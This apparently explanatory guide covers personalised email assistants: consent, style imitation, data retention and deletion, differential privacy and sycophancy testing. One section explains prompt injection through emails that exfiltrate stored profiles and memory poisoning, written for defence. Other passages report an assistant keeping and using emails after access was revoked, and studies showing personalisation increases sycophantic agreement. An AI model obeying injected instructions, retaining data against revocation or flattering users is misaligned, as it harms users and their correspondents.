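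The request names the company, the messages and the purpose, and it rules out the uses most likely to surprise Maya. If the company did want to infer her personality or choose ads, it should ask about each separately and give an example of what it might conclude. People are bad at predicting what can be inferred about them, so showing Maya a few real conclusions from her own messages would inform her better than a general warning. The company must also be able to keep its promise about deletion, which is difficult if a model has already been trained on her emails.

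Maya can consent only for herself, and at work she may not be free to do even that. Her employer usually owns her work account and can decide what software may read it. If she connects the account to a personal agent without permission, she may be disclosing her employer's secrets. But her employer can't consent to personality inference on her behalf, and European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse a request from their employer.

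| Whose agreement | What it can cover | What it can't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Learning from her own words, and a style profile of her | Her employer's secrets, or profiles of the people she writes to |
| Employer | Which software may read work accounts, and for what business purpose | The personal consent of employees or outsiders |
| Correspondent | Reuse of the messages he wrote, for the purpose he agreed to | Other people's words that he quoted or forwarded |

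Some users might add a line to the bottom of their emails to warn that an AI assistant reads the replies. If Maya does this, the warning is useful to Tom because he can phone her about his hospital appointment instead. But replying to her emails doesn't mean he consents, because he may have to answer them to do his job. A company that wants to train a shared model on his messages, or keep a profile of him, should ask him directly and leave his messages out if he doesn't reply.

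## Teaching a model to write in someone's style

When someone agrees to share her sent messages, software can use them to learn how she writes. An early large-scale system was Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests the rest of a sentence as the user types. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gmail Smart Compose*, describe how it combines two models. The general model is a neural network trained on billions of emails from many users. The personal model is a much simpler program that counts which words tend to follow which in one user's sent mail from the past few months. For each possible next word, Smart Compose mixes the two models' probabilities:

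P(word) = α × P_personal(word) + (1 − α) × P_general(word)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that α is 0.4 and Maya has typed "Thanks for the". The general model gives "update" a probability of 10% and "draft" 1%, while her personal model gives "update" 2% and "draft" 20%. In the mixture, "update" gets 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10%, or 6.8%, and "draft" gets 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 1%, or 8.6%. Smart Compose would therefore rank "draft" above "update".

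Google tried 11 values of α on real emails, and 0.4 worked best. A lower value gives too little weight to the user's habits, and a higher one relies too much on the personal model, which uses only the last few words. Adding the personal models made users click on suggestions about 6% more often. One likely reason for the small gain is that Smart Compose only finishes sentences the user has already started in her own words. Current language models write the whole message, so they must also get the greeting, the length and the order of the points right.

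### Examples, descriptions and weights

The quickest way to show a language model someone's style is to put a few of their old emails in the prompt and ask it to imitate them. This needs no training and very little data. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried up to 20 excerpts per author and got the best results with five. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) found that going from two examples to ten made little difference.

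Choosing the right examples is harder. In tests by Wang and colleagues, imitations were worse when the examples were the writer's old emails on the same subject than when they were chosen at random. A program that identifies authors put the right person among its top five guesses for 69% of imitated emails with random examples, but 36% with same-subject examples, perhaps because the latter showed too little of the writer's range. A model may also copy an example's content. If Maya's last email to Tom set a deadline of Thursday, the model may put Thursday in the new draft too.

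A written style profile avoids some of this copying. A language model describes the style of a person's writing samples, and the system adds that description to later prompts. The profile in *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) includes sentence length, hedging, transitional phrases, paragraph density and formatting. The paper's system writes a draft, revises it to match the profile and four writing samples, then scores the result and revises it again. Its instructions forbid changes to the facts. People can also make a profile themselves. The University of Maryland's *Email Style Exercise* has participants give ChatGPT 10 to 15 recent emails, think about the two or three audiences they write to most, and save the resulting guide for reuse.

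Maya can read such a profile and delete a line she disagrees with. But a short description leaves out most of what makes her writing recognisable, and a second attempt might produce a different one. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) had a language model list five distinctive traits for each of ten bloggers, three times per blogger. On average, two lists for the same blogger shared fewer than two traits.

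Developers can also train weights for one user. *Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2024) describes an email assistant that can run entirely on the user's own computer. For each old email, a language model first writes an instruction that could have produced it, such as "Ask Tom to cut the draft to one page by Thursday". Training then adjusts the weights so that the model responds to that instruction with something close to the real email. Drafts from a model trained on 75 to 100 emails shared about as many words and phrases with the real messages as drafts from one trained on several hundred. Training usually took less than an hour on one powerful graphics card, and the trained model could write an average email on a laptop in about six seconds.

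| Route | Data needed | Cost | Can the user inspect it? | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | About five messages | No training, but a longer prompt for every draft | Yes, if the product shows which messages it used | Copied sentences, old facts, examples written for the wrong audience |
| Style profile in words | About 10 to 15 messages | One analysis, then a short addition to each prompt | Yes, and she can edit it | Vague descriptions, exaggerated habits |
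| User-specific weights | About 75 to 100 messages | Training and storage for each user | No, she can only judge the drafts | Hidden errors, memorised details, habits that go out of date |

In every comparison by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, fine-tuned models imitated the users better than models given retrieved examples. However, their base models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, and a newer model may use examples better. A written profile with a few examples is a sensible place to start, because the user can correct it and the developer can easily discard it if it doesn't help.

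### Preparing the messages

All three routes work badly if the samples contain other people's writing. For Maya's emails, the preparation might go as follows:

1. Take only messages that she sent during the period she agreed to. Leave out forwarded messages and standard templates.
2. Delete quoted replies, legal disclaimers and the signature block with her job title and phone number. Keep "Hi Tom" and "Best, Maya". Chen and colleagues removed greetings and closing phrases from the general model's training data, but a style profile needs them because they are among a writer's most regular habits.
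3. Leave out replies that software drafted, as far as the records show which these are. Emails from before she turned on a drafting tool are safer.
4. Replace names, addresses and account numbers with placeholders, so that the model is less likely to repeat them.
5. Sort the messages by audience, such as her manager, her colleagues and her friends.
6. Hold back the most recent messages for testing.

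If the system mixes Maya's notes to her manager with her jokes to a friend, it may produce an average that suits neither reader. Consistent samples also seem easier to imitate. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested how well six language models could imitate product reviewers. For five of the models, the imitations were clearly closer when a reviewer's samples resembled one another. But sorting messages by audience leaves fewer for each one, so someone who rarely writes to her manager may have too few to train separate weights.

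Suppose 1,000 of Maya's emails from January to October remain after cleaning. The developer could use the 800 from January to August as samples and the 200 from September and October as a test. A random split would often put one email from a conversation in the samples and another in the test, so the model could do well by repeating phrases from the samples. Testing on later emails also shows whether the profile still fits after Maya changes jobs.

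The test requests must not reveal her style either. Sawant first gave a model the opening sentence of each real blog post and asked it to write the rest. Even when the model had no other information about the blogger, a second model judged that half of the results could be by the same person. When Sawant replaced the opening sentences with neutral summaries of the content, the figure fell to 22%.

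### One request, two drafts

Suppose Maya types this instruction: "Tell Tom the table is right now but the summary is still too long. Half a page, by Friday." Without a style profile, a model might write:

> Dear Tom, I hope you are well. Thank you for revising the table, which is now correct. However, the summary is still too long. Please could you reduce it to half a page by Friday? Do let me know if you have any questions. Kind regards, Maya

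Her style profile for colleagues might read: "Opens with 'Hi' and a first name. Thanks the person, then asks for one thing as a question. Uses contractions. Often adds a short apology with an exclamation mark. Signs off 'Best, Maya'." With this profile, the draft becomes:

> Hi Tom, thanks for fixing the table. The summary's still a bit long. Could you get it down to half a page by Friday? Sorry to be a pain again! Best, Maya

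The second draft is shorter and sounds more like Maya, but it softens "too long" to "a bit long" and adds an apology she didn't ask for. If this is her third request and she is annoyed, Tom will get the wrong impression. The profile records how she usually writes to colleagues and doesn't show how she feels today. A careful system would copy her greetings and sentence length freely, but add thanks, praise or apologies only when the instruction called for them.

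### Style features in Gmail and ChatGPT

Gmail's "Help me write" drafts a whole message from a short instruction like Maya's. Gmail also bases the replies it drafts on the user's past emails, and users can edit any draft before they send it.

OpenAI has tested a similar feature called Writing Style. According to the technology site Stuff, its set-up window offers to "write in your voice by referencing examples from your connected apps". This wording suggests that ChatGPT puts examples in the prompt rather than training weights for each user. *ChatGPT will be able to mimic the user's style through connected applications*, an article on the Ukrainian site dev.ua, lists Gmail, Slack, Google Drive and Notion as sources. Documents in Drive and Notion often have several authors, so ChatGPT would have to identify which passages the user wrote.

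In September, subscribers with ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks that can use connected apps, didn't necessarily have Writing Style. OpenAI (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work on July 9 and began to roll it out to most paid plans. Writing Style attracted attention on September 4, when a user posted about it on X, and both Stuff and dev.ua described it as a test open to only some people. OpenAI may have extended access to Writing Style since then.

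### How close the imitations come

Early benchmarks for personalised writing measured style poorly. LaMP, published in 2024, gave models a person's history and scored them on seven tasks, such as writing headlines and predicting product ratings. LongLaMP extended it to longer texts, but its scores mostly reflect how many words a draft shares with the person's own text, so a draft with the right content can score well in the wrong style.

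Newer studies use author verification, in which a program trained on human writing judges whether two texts have the same author. Wang and colleagues applied it to AI imitations of 400 everyday writers, whose writing came from the Enron emails, news articles, forum posts and blogs. Each model received a summary of a real text and wrote its own version, with either no examples of the author's writing or five. The table gives the share of imitations that the programs attributed to the real author, averaged over the four models that were given both tests.

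| Type of text | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 94% | 96% |
| Emails | 85% | 96% |
| Forum posts | 53% | 61% |
| Blogs | 9% | 19% |

The 96% for emails overstates how well the models imitated each person, because they scored 85% without seeing any of that person's writing. The programs must have relied heavily on content or on features that many work emails share. In a harder test, a program had to pick the author out of 150 Enron employees. The right person was among its top five guesses for about 28% of the drafts written without examples and about 60% of those written with them. The examples clearly helped, but random guessing would achieve only 3%, so part of the score still came from subject matter.

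Models did worse in Sawant's study, which tested how well they imitated 50 bloggers. He compared drafts written with no personal information, with five sample posts, with a written profile, and with samples plus statistics and examples of styles to avoid. A verification program gave pairs of genuine posts an average similarity score of 0.756 when they were by the same blogger and 0.626 when they were by different bloggers. All four kinds of draft scored between 0.48 and 0.51 against the target blogger, lower than the average for posts by different bloggers.

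The personal information did affect the drafts, because the program could usually identify which ones imitated the same blogger. But the style of the underlying model, a medium-sized Qwen 3, was much stronger. When Sawant used another language model as the judge, the written profile appeared to work best. The judge found 54% of a blogger's typical traits in those drafts and only 43% in the blogger's own posts. An imitation can't be more like the blogger's writing than the real posts are, so the judge was probably favouring drafts that matched the kind of description a language model writes.

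More capable models have not always done better. Gupta and Ishihara chose 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles and gave each model three reviews by the person it was imitating. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations passed a verification test 32.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 0% and 1.5% for the other four models. But Gemini's reviews contained about 700 exact matches with sentences in the samples, even when the prompt told it not to copy, compared with 58 matches between different reviews by the same people. The other models mostly repeated a reviewer's favourite phrases less than the reviewer did.

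*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after trying several kinds of prompt, from a plain request to detailed role-playing. These failures may be due more to prompting than to the limits of language models. Gupta and Ishihara cite an experiment by Alperin and colleagues in which attacks designed to fool verification programs succeeded up to 78% of the time. Companies have also released stronger models since January 2026, when Gupta and Ishihara's were current.

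People are easier to fool than verification programs. Nicolicioiu and colleagues showed people emails supposedly written by an acquaintance and asked which ones seemed to come from a computer. The participants suspected 6 of 25 genuine emails, 7 of 25 from a model trained on most of the acquaintance's emails, 8 of 25 from a model trained on only 75, and 16 of 25 from a model trained on none. With only 25 emails in each group, the first three results can't be reliably distinguished. But the experiment suggests that a fraudster with 75 stolen emails could produce a plausible imitation.

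Six users also rated drafts from models trained on their own emails as more useful, giving them about 2.6 out of 3, compared with 2.1 for drafts from a model that was given retrieved examples but not trained on their emails.

Writers may also accept a draft as their own when a program can still detect the AI's style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people wrote texts such as wedding vows and apology letters, some alone and some by editing an AI draft. Editing moved the drafts towards the person's own style, but a verification program still scored them as closer to AI writing than to what the person wrote alone. The writers rated both kinds of text as equally typical of them. They may have missed the remaining signs of AI, or the program may have measured features they don't care about. The program also compared texts from different tasks, such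 as vows with an apology, which could make the edited texts look less personal than they were.

A developer of an email assistant should give more weight to the judgement of the writer and her recipients than to a verification score. The score is still a useful check, because a writer who has just read a fluent draft may forget how she would have put it herself.

### Sounding alike

If millions of people start from drafts by the same few models, their writing could become more uniform. Baumler and colleagues found this effect on a small scale: model drafts edited by different people resembled one another more than the texts people wrote alone did, though less than the unedited drafts did. The edited drafts were also closer in style to other people's edited drafts than to their own editors' unaided writing.

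Style profiles should reduce this effect, but Sawant's figures suggest that they won't remove it. Drafts that imitated different bloggers had an average similarity of 0.858, compared with 0.626 for genuine posts by different people. Some uniformity is harmless. Office emails were formulaic long before language models, and Tom loses nothing if Maya's note about a deadline reads like everyone else's. Uniformity matters more in a eulogy. Some participants in Baumler and colleagues' study had to add religious language or change American spellings, so writers whose style is far from the model's default may have more work to do.

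### Saying what the writer didn't mean

A model's draft can also change the writer's message. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had three language models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. The models' edits changed the meaning more than the students' own revisions did and pushed the essays in a common direction. They also roughly doubled the amount of emotional language, both positive and negative.

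Asking only for grammar corrections didn't prevent this. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A grammar edit removed "perhaps" and changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is close to the opposite.

In another experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and some could use a language model. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side, and heavy users more often said their essays were not in their voice. But participants chose how much to use the model, so people without a firm opinion may have let it write more.

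The usual reply is that the user reads the draft before sending it, which works for facts she knows. Participants in the study by Baumler and colleagues reported correcting the content of about 31% of their drafts, for example by changing "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". A shift in feeling is easier to miss, especially when the draft uses her own phrases. Maya might approve "Sorry to be a pain again!" without thinking, because she has written it so often. Software could highlight any apology, promise or opinion that wasn't in her instruction.

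### Misleading the recipient

Recipients may take a familiar style as a sign that the sender chose the words herself. Baumler and colleagues warn that hiding a model's contribution makes it harder for readers to know who they are dealing with. A style profile makes this worse by removing the stiffness that might have made them suspect a model wrote the text.

People have long sent letters that secretaries drafted, and a sender who approves a message takes responsibility for it. This is a good defence of these tools for most work email, where Tom needs to know what to change and by when. It is weaker for an apology or a condolence letter, because the recipient values, in part, the trouble someone took to find the words. Still, after trying both methods, 58 of the 81 participants said they would rather edit an AI draft in future when personal style mattered, and 20 said they would rather write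 alone.

Nobody in the study showed the texts to their intended readers, so we can't tell from it whether a spouse would mind learning that a model had drafted the vows. Abdulhai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI assistance changed the tone of conversations and how people saw each other. Until someone asks recipients directly, a reasonable test is whether the sender would be embarrassed if the reader found out. Maya could comfortably admit that software drafted her note about the summary. If Tom's father died and she would not want Tom to know that a model had written her condolences, she should write them herself or tell him she had help.

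## Storing, limiting and deleting a model of a person

Software has to read what Tom wrote before it can draft Maya's reply, and each step of the process can leave a copy. When he emails her about the hospital appointment, Maya's assistant fetches the email and adds it to a prompt. It answers in a chat that quotes Tom, and it may save a note that he is having treatment. Maya's reply becomes another sample for her style profile, or for model weights trained on her sent mail. The company's servers log the request, and the chat may help to train the next shared model if the company's terms allow it.

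| Trace | Who can read it | What deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fetched text | The company that runs the assistant | The end of the request, unless the system keeps a searchable copy |
| Chat that quotes the email | Maya, and sometimes the company's reviewers or her workplace's administrators | Deleting the chat, unless a reviewer's copy remains |
| Saved memory | Maya, and any connected app that receives it | Deleting the memory and every source that could recreate it |
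| Style profile | Maya, if the product shows it | Deleting the profile, or rebuilding it without the message |
| User-specific weights | Nobody directly, though drafts may repeat details | Deleting the weights, or retraining them without the message |
| Logs and backups | Some of the company's staff, and a court that demands them | Usually an expiry date |
| Shared training data | Staff and contractors, and any user to whom the model repeats a fragment | Removal from the data, but only for models trained later |

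### What ChatGPT and Gemini keep

OpenAI says in its terms for connected Google apps that an ordinary connection to Gmail doesn't automatically create a personal index of the user's mail. It also promises not to train its general models on data taken directly from those apps, with three exceptions. It may use the data if Maya submits the conversation as feedback, if she pastes the email into a chat herself, or if ChatGPT's response includes it. The last exception is broad, because a useful answer about Tom's email will usually repeat some of it. Maya can avoid this by turning off the setting "Improve the model for everyone".

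Disconnecting Gmail stops future access but doesn't delete chats or memories. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that saved memories are stored separately from chats, so to remove the information about Tom's appointment, Maya has to delete both the chat and the memory. The option "Don't mention this again" deletes neither. The memory summary she can read may omit details, so ChatGPT may still store information about Tom even if the summary doesn't mention him. If she turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from her old chats.

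A deleted chat disappears from Maya's account at once. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already removed the link to her identity or must keep the chat for security or legal reasons. For several months in 2025, for example, a US court order in the New York Times' copyright suit made OpenAI keep chats that many consumers had deleted.

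Copies can also reach other companies. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, when ChatGPT uses a connected app, it may send the app's provider relevant parts of the conversation and, where permitted, existing memories. A note about Tom's treatment could in principle reach a scheduling service this way, and deleting the note from ChatGPT wouldn't delete the service's copy. At some organisations with Enterprise or Edu accounts, authorised administrators can read records of conversations.

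Google's terms depend on which version of Gemini reads the email. Google's *Here’s how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026) says that Gemini in Gmail processes only what the user asks about and doesn't keep the data afterwards. If Maya also connects her inbox to the separate Gemini app, Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* says that the app's own terms apply and that Google may use the shared data to train models.

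The Gemini app deletes saved chats after 18 months by default, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). If a human reviewer has seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it, but without a link to the user's account. Turning off the "Keep activity" setting reduces the storage time for new chats to 72 hours, but also makes Gmail unavailable as a connected app. A user who wants the app to read her email must therefore let Google save her chats, which it can use for training. She can still delete them by hand or shorten the 18-month period to three months.

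Google tells users who want the Gemini app to forget something in an email to delete the chats that mention it and also disconnect Gmail. If Maya only disconnects Gmail, the app may still find Tom's appointment in an old chat. If she only deletes the chats, it may find the email again. Deleting the email may take days to affect Gemini's answers. Tom can't use any of these controls himself.

### The Instinct case

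In August 2026, Claire Vo, the founder of an AI product company, disconnected the personal assistant Instinct from her Google account. Three hours later, Instinct summarised her emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026) concludes from her account and press reports that Instinct was using copies it had kept for later searches. The last stored email dated from before she disconnected, so the evidence does not confirm that Instinct could still read her Gmail.

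The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) reports that when Vo asked for an explanation, Instinct answered that it had stored the emails in plain text. Chatbots can be wrong about how they work, so this detail is less certain than the summary she received. Another tester, Peter Yang, said Instinct wouldn't delete his Gmail records until the company added a deletion tool after public complaints. The company told the Wall Street Journal it was taking the concerns seriously.

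Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which the company revised five days after the incident, says that users can revoke access to their Google data and request its deletion, which are still separate steps. The company promises not to train models on data received from Google Workspace, which includes Gmail. Users can opt out of training on their other data, but Instinct may keep using models it has already trained, and it may still train on material flagged for safety review.

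Instinct had an ordinary reason to copy emails, since an assistant can search its own index faster and more flexibly than it can search Gmail. But Vo had no choice about the copies when she left. The company could have asked her, on the screen where she disconnected Gmail, whether to delete them.

### Keeping less

The first way to protect Maya is to fetch only the few emails that a task requires, because a company can't leak a copy it never made. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta lets Muse's users separate permission to read from permission to change things, and limit either to one task, service or period. A narrow permission limits what the agent can fetch, but not how long Meta keeps the results.

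Panza can process email on the user's own device, which avoids sending it to a company. However, smaller models make more mistakes, and a thief or a relative who shares the password may gain access to everything. A phone may also copy its data to an online backup. For requests too large for its devices, Apple uses servers designed to delete the data after answering, and publishes the server software so that outside researchers can inspect it. Inspection provides stronger evidence than a privacy policy, though most users have to rely on the researchers.

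If a company stores profiles, it should store each user's separately. In a shared database, one faulty filter could let the assistant use Maya's notes about Tom in its answer to another customer. The company can also encrypt each profile with a different key. Destroying a profile's key then makes every copy of that profile unreadable, including copies in backups that would be slow to search, unless someone has saved a decrypted version.

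Expiry dates help with information that people forget to delete, but they have to apply to the profile as well as the messages. Suppose a system deletes emails after a month but updates Maya's style profile by combining 90% of the old version with 10% from the new emails. After 12 more updates, the first month's emails still have 0.9^12, or about 28%, of their original influence on the profile. If the system instead rebuilt the profile every month using only the emails it still held, expired emails would stop influencing it at the next rebuild.

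Federated learning lets a company train a shared model without collecting users' messages. Each phone downloads the current model, trains it briefly on its owner's messages, and sends back only the changes to the weights. The server averages the changes from many phones and updates the model. Maya's personal profile can stay on her phone throughout.

The changes can still reveal the messages behind them. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed images and text from changes of this kind. Developers can use a cryptographic method called secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the changes from many phones. The server then can't examine Maya's changes separately, but the finished model may still have memorised something she wrote.

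### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a finished model can reveal about any one person. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and colleagues introduced it in 2006. To apply it at user level, imagine two collections of data, D and D′, that differ only in the data from one user. A training procedure M, which includes some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any such pair and any set S of possible results,

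P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means that any result would be almost equally likely with either collection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With δ at 0 and ε at 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with one collection as with the other. If someone thought it equally likely that the developer had used D or D′, seeing the finished model could make them at most about 73% sure of which it was. With ε at 8, they could become 99.97% sure, so a claim of differential privacy means little without the value of ε.

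The unit of protection matters as much as ε. Some systems protect only single messages, which gives much weaker protection to someone with 4,000 of them, because a habit or an illness may appear in hundreds. User-level protection covers everything a user contributed.

For example, suppose a developer wants to know how often people open emails with "Hi". Each of 10,000 users contributes a number between 0 and 1, the share of their emails that open this way, and the developer averages these numbers. Replacing one user's data can change the average by at most 1/10,000. The developer then adds random noise to the average, drawn from a Laplace distribution (a curve with a sharp peak at zero) with a scale of 1/(10,000 × ε). With ε at 1, the average error is only 0.01 percentage points, and the result meets the definition with δ at 0.

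Training a model follows the same principle. The program limits how much each user's data can change the weights, adds up the changes, and adds noise in proportion to the limit. The more users there are, the less the noise affects the model. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), Xu, Zhang and colleagues reported training more than 20 models for Google's phone keyboard this way, on data that stayed on people's phones.

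Differential privacy can't hide Maya's data in her own profile. The profile needs the share of her emails that open with "Hi", and replacing her data could change that share from 0 to 1. With ε at 1, the noise would have a scale of 1, as large as the share's whole range. Better noise wouldn't help, because the definition requires nearly the same result regardless of whose data went in, while a personal profile is useful only because it depends on the person. Differential privacy can protect Maya's data from other users of a shared model, but her profile needs access controls and deletion.

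Differential privacy might still protect Maya's correspondents. For each of the 200 people she writes to, the system could calculate the share of her emails to that person that open with "Hi", then average the 200 shares. Replacing everything she wrote to Tom would change that average by at most 1/200. With ε at 1, the noise added to hide such a change would cause an average error of half a percentage point, so the profile would record her habit accurately while revealing very little about her messages to him.

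Keeping the same level of protection adds more error as the profile grows. If the profile contains 20 such measurements and the total ε must stay at 1, dividing it equally gives each measurement 0.05, and the average error rises to 10 percentage points. A set of personal weights contains far more than 20 numbers, and 200 correspondents are few compared with the users of a phone keyboard. Maya may also discuss Tom's illness with Priya, another of the 200, and the method would count that email as part of Priya's data.

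A memory that Tom is in hospital can't have this protection, because its whole content depends on him. In a shared model that protects each account holder, Tom and Priya get a weaker guarantee than Maya. If Priya's messages are in ten users' inboxes and ε is 1 for each user, the limit on how much her messages can change the probability of a result rises from a factor of 2.7 to e^10, or about 22,000. To give her and Tom a stronger guarantee, a developer would have to work out who wrote or appears in each message across all the inboxes, which is itself intrusive.

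### Deleting what the system inferred

If Maya deletes Tom's email, the system's note "Tom is having hospital treatment" remains, because it is stored separately. Trait scores and lines in a style profile remain for the same reason. To delete these reliably, the system has to record which messages each conclusion came from. When a message is deleted, the system can then delete the conclusion or work it out again from the remaining messages. Some conclusions would survive, such as a habit that appears in 300 emails when only one of them is deleted.

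It is sometimes reasonable to delete the messages and keep the conclusions drawn from them. A one-page description of Maya's style exposes far less about her correspondents than 4,000 emails do. But once the emails are gone, nobody can check a disputed line of the description against them. The developer should show Maya the description before deleting the emails, so that she can compare the two.

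A message is fairly easy to remove from personal weights. They take little time to train, so a developer can delete them and train new ones without that message. Removing it from a shared model is harder, because training mixes everyone's data in the same weights and a large model costs too much to retrain for each request.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data with less computation than retraining the whole model. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into groups, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions. To delete a user's data, the developer retrains only the model for that user's group. The deletion is exact because the new model never sees the deleted data. But with 20 groups, deletion requests from 20 random users would require retraining about 13 of the models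 on average, and running 20 large language models for every answer would be very expensive.

Approximate methods, which adjust a finished model to make it behave as if it had never seen the data, are less reliable. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. When the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. Newer methods may do better, but a company that offers approximate unlearning should say how it tested for traces of the data, and shouldn't describe the result as deletion.

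Even exact unlearning changes only the model. It doesn't recall an email the assistant has sent or remove a note from another company's database. Keeping private messages out of shared training is more dependable, but company policies on this can change. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which had used people's chats for training only if they agreed, began using them unless they objected.

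### Hostile instructions in messages

A stored profile can also leak through the messages that an assistant reads. When Maya asks for a summary of her new mail, the emails go into the same prompt as her request, and the model doesn't always distinguish her instructions from text in the emails. In an attack called prompt injection, someone sends her an email with hidden instructions to reveal what the assistant has stored about her. If the model follows them, private details could end up in a message or web request that the attacker can read.

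The newsletter Ambient Advantage described a demonstration in which SafeBreach Labs, a security research group, took control of Gemini's voice assistant through messages on services such as WhatsApp and Slack. The effects of an attack can also persist after the message that carried it is deleted. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hostile content could plant false memories in ChatGPT that affected later conversations.

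A profile makes a successful attack worse because it may list the user's family, health and worries on one page, whereas an attacker with only the inbox would have to search thousands of messages.

Companies try to filter out hostile instructions. Instinct uses one system to screen incoming content and another to check the agent's actions, according to Huxiu's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), an interview with its founder, Noah Shinn. Filters help, but attackers can try many times. If a filter stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

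A safer design limits what a successful attack could achieve. The model that summarises strangers' emails doesn't need Maya's profile or permission to send anything. A separate model can add her style when she asks for a draft, and she can approve the message before it is sent. Approval works only if the system asks for it sparingly. Axios reported that Meta executives were concerned that people who must approve every small action start approving requests by reflex. Meta uses a separate system called Sentinel to decide which of Muse's actions to allow, block or refer to the user.

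### A checklist

Anyone choosing a personalised assistant can ask its developer these questions. A developer who can't answer them probably doesn't know where all the copies are.

- Access: Can the user see every saved memory and inferred trait, and the messages behind each one? Who else can read them, including reviewers, employers and connected apps? EFF's *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools* advises people to check browser extensions and other add-ons as well, since these are easy to lose track of.
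- Correction: Can the user change or reject a conclusion, and will the next automatic update restore it? Can a correspondent like Tom ask for a correction without opening an account?
- Export: Can the user download her profile in a form she can read? Personal weights are of little use to her, because they work only with the model they were trained for. The file should leave out her correspondents' messages unless she asks for them, because it is one more copy to protect.
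- Deletion: Does disconnecting an account also delete the messages already fetched from it, or at least offer to? Does deleting a message remove the memories, profile entries and weights based on it? By what date will logs and backups expire, and what will the company keep after that?
- Testing: What happens if the user emails herself an invented fact, such as a nickname for the office printer, lets the assistant learn it, deletes every copy she can find and asks about it a month later? If the assistant still knows the nickname, a copy has survived. If it doesn't, there may still be one that it no longer searches.

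## Testing whether a personalised model serves or flatters its user

It is easier to test whether an assistant remembers a small detail than whether its advice is good, because an answer that flatters the user can look like one that suits her. Suppose Maya asks if her report is ready for the committee, and her profile includes a note that she hates rewriting. She hopes to hear "Yes, send it", but that answer is wrong if the report has a serious gap.

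### How personalisation can teach agreement

If Maya usually picks answers that agree with her, a personalised reward model will score agreement higher, and training on those scores will make agreement more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has this effect. The size of the effect depends on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose that before training, a model agrees with a mistaken claim of Maya's 20% of the time, and that agreeing earns 0.5 points more than correcting her. With a β of 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7, and the model then agrees about 40% of the time. With a β of 0.1, it agrees about 97% of the time. The risk is lower if the original model already gets the fact right almost every time. If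 it agreed with the mistake only 0.1% of the time, a β of 0.5 would raise that to about 0.3%.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake.

The average person's preference for agreement seems fairly weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of comparisons between answers. In one, Community Alignment, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 15.8% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 14.3%. The gap was about 9 to 11 points in the other two collections, but it was often largest where the user deserved agreement.

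One user's comparisons could be more lopsided than those of thousands of people. Some of the mistaken beliefs in a large group cancel out, while one user's beliefs bias the ratings in the same direction every time. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who asks a question also rates the answers, because people reward answers that share their own mistakes. They haven't tested this, but personalised reward models normally learn from such ratings.

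A better profile can add to the problem, because a model can't side with an opinion it doesn't know about. Once Maya's profile records that she distrusts the finance department, the model can take her side over a disputed invoice even if she asks a neutral question. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests for this kind of sycophancy, where the belief comes from an earlier conversation rather than the current prompt.

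### Experiments with memory and long histories

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 38 US students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending it about 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person asking had done anything wrong.

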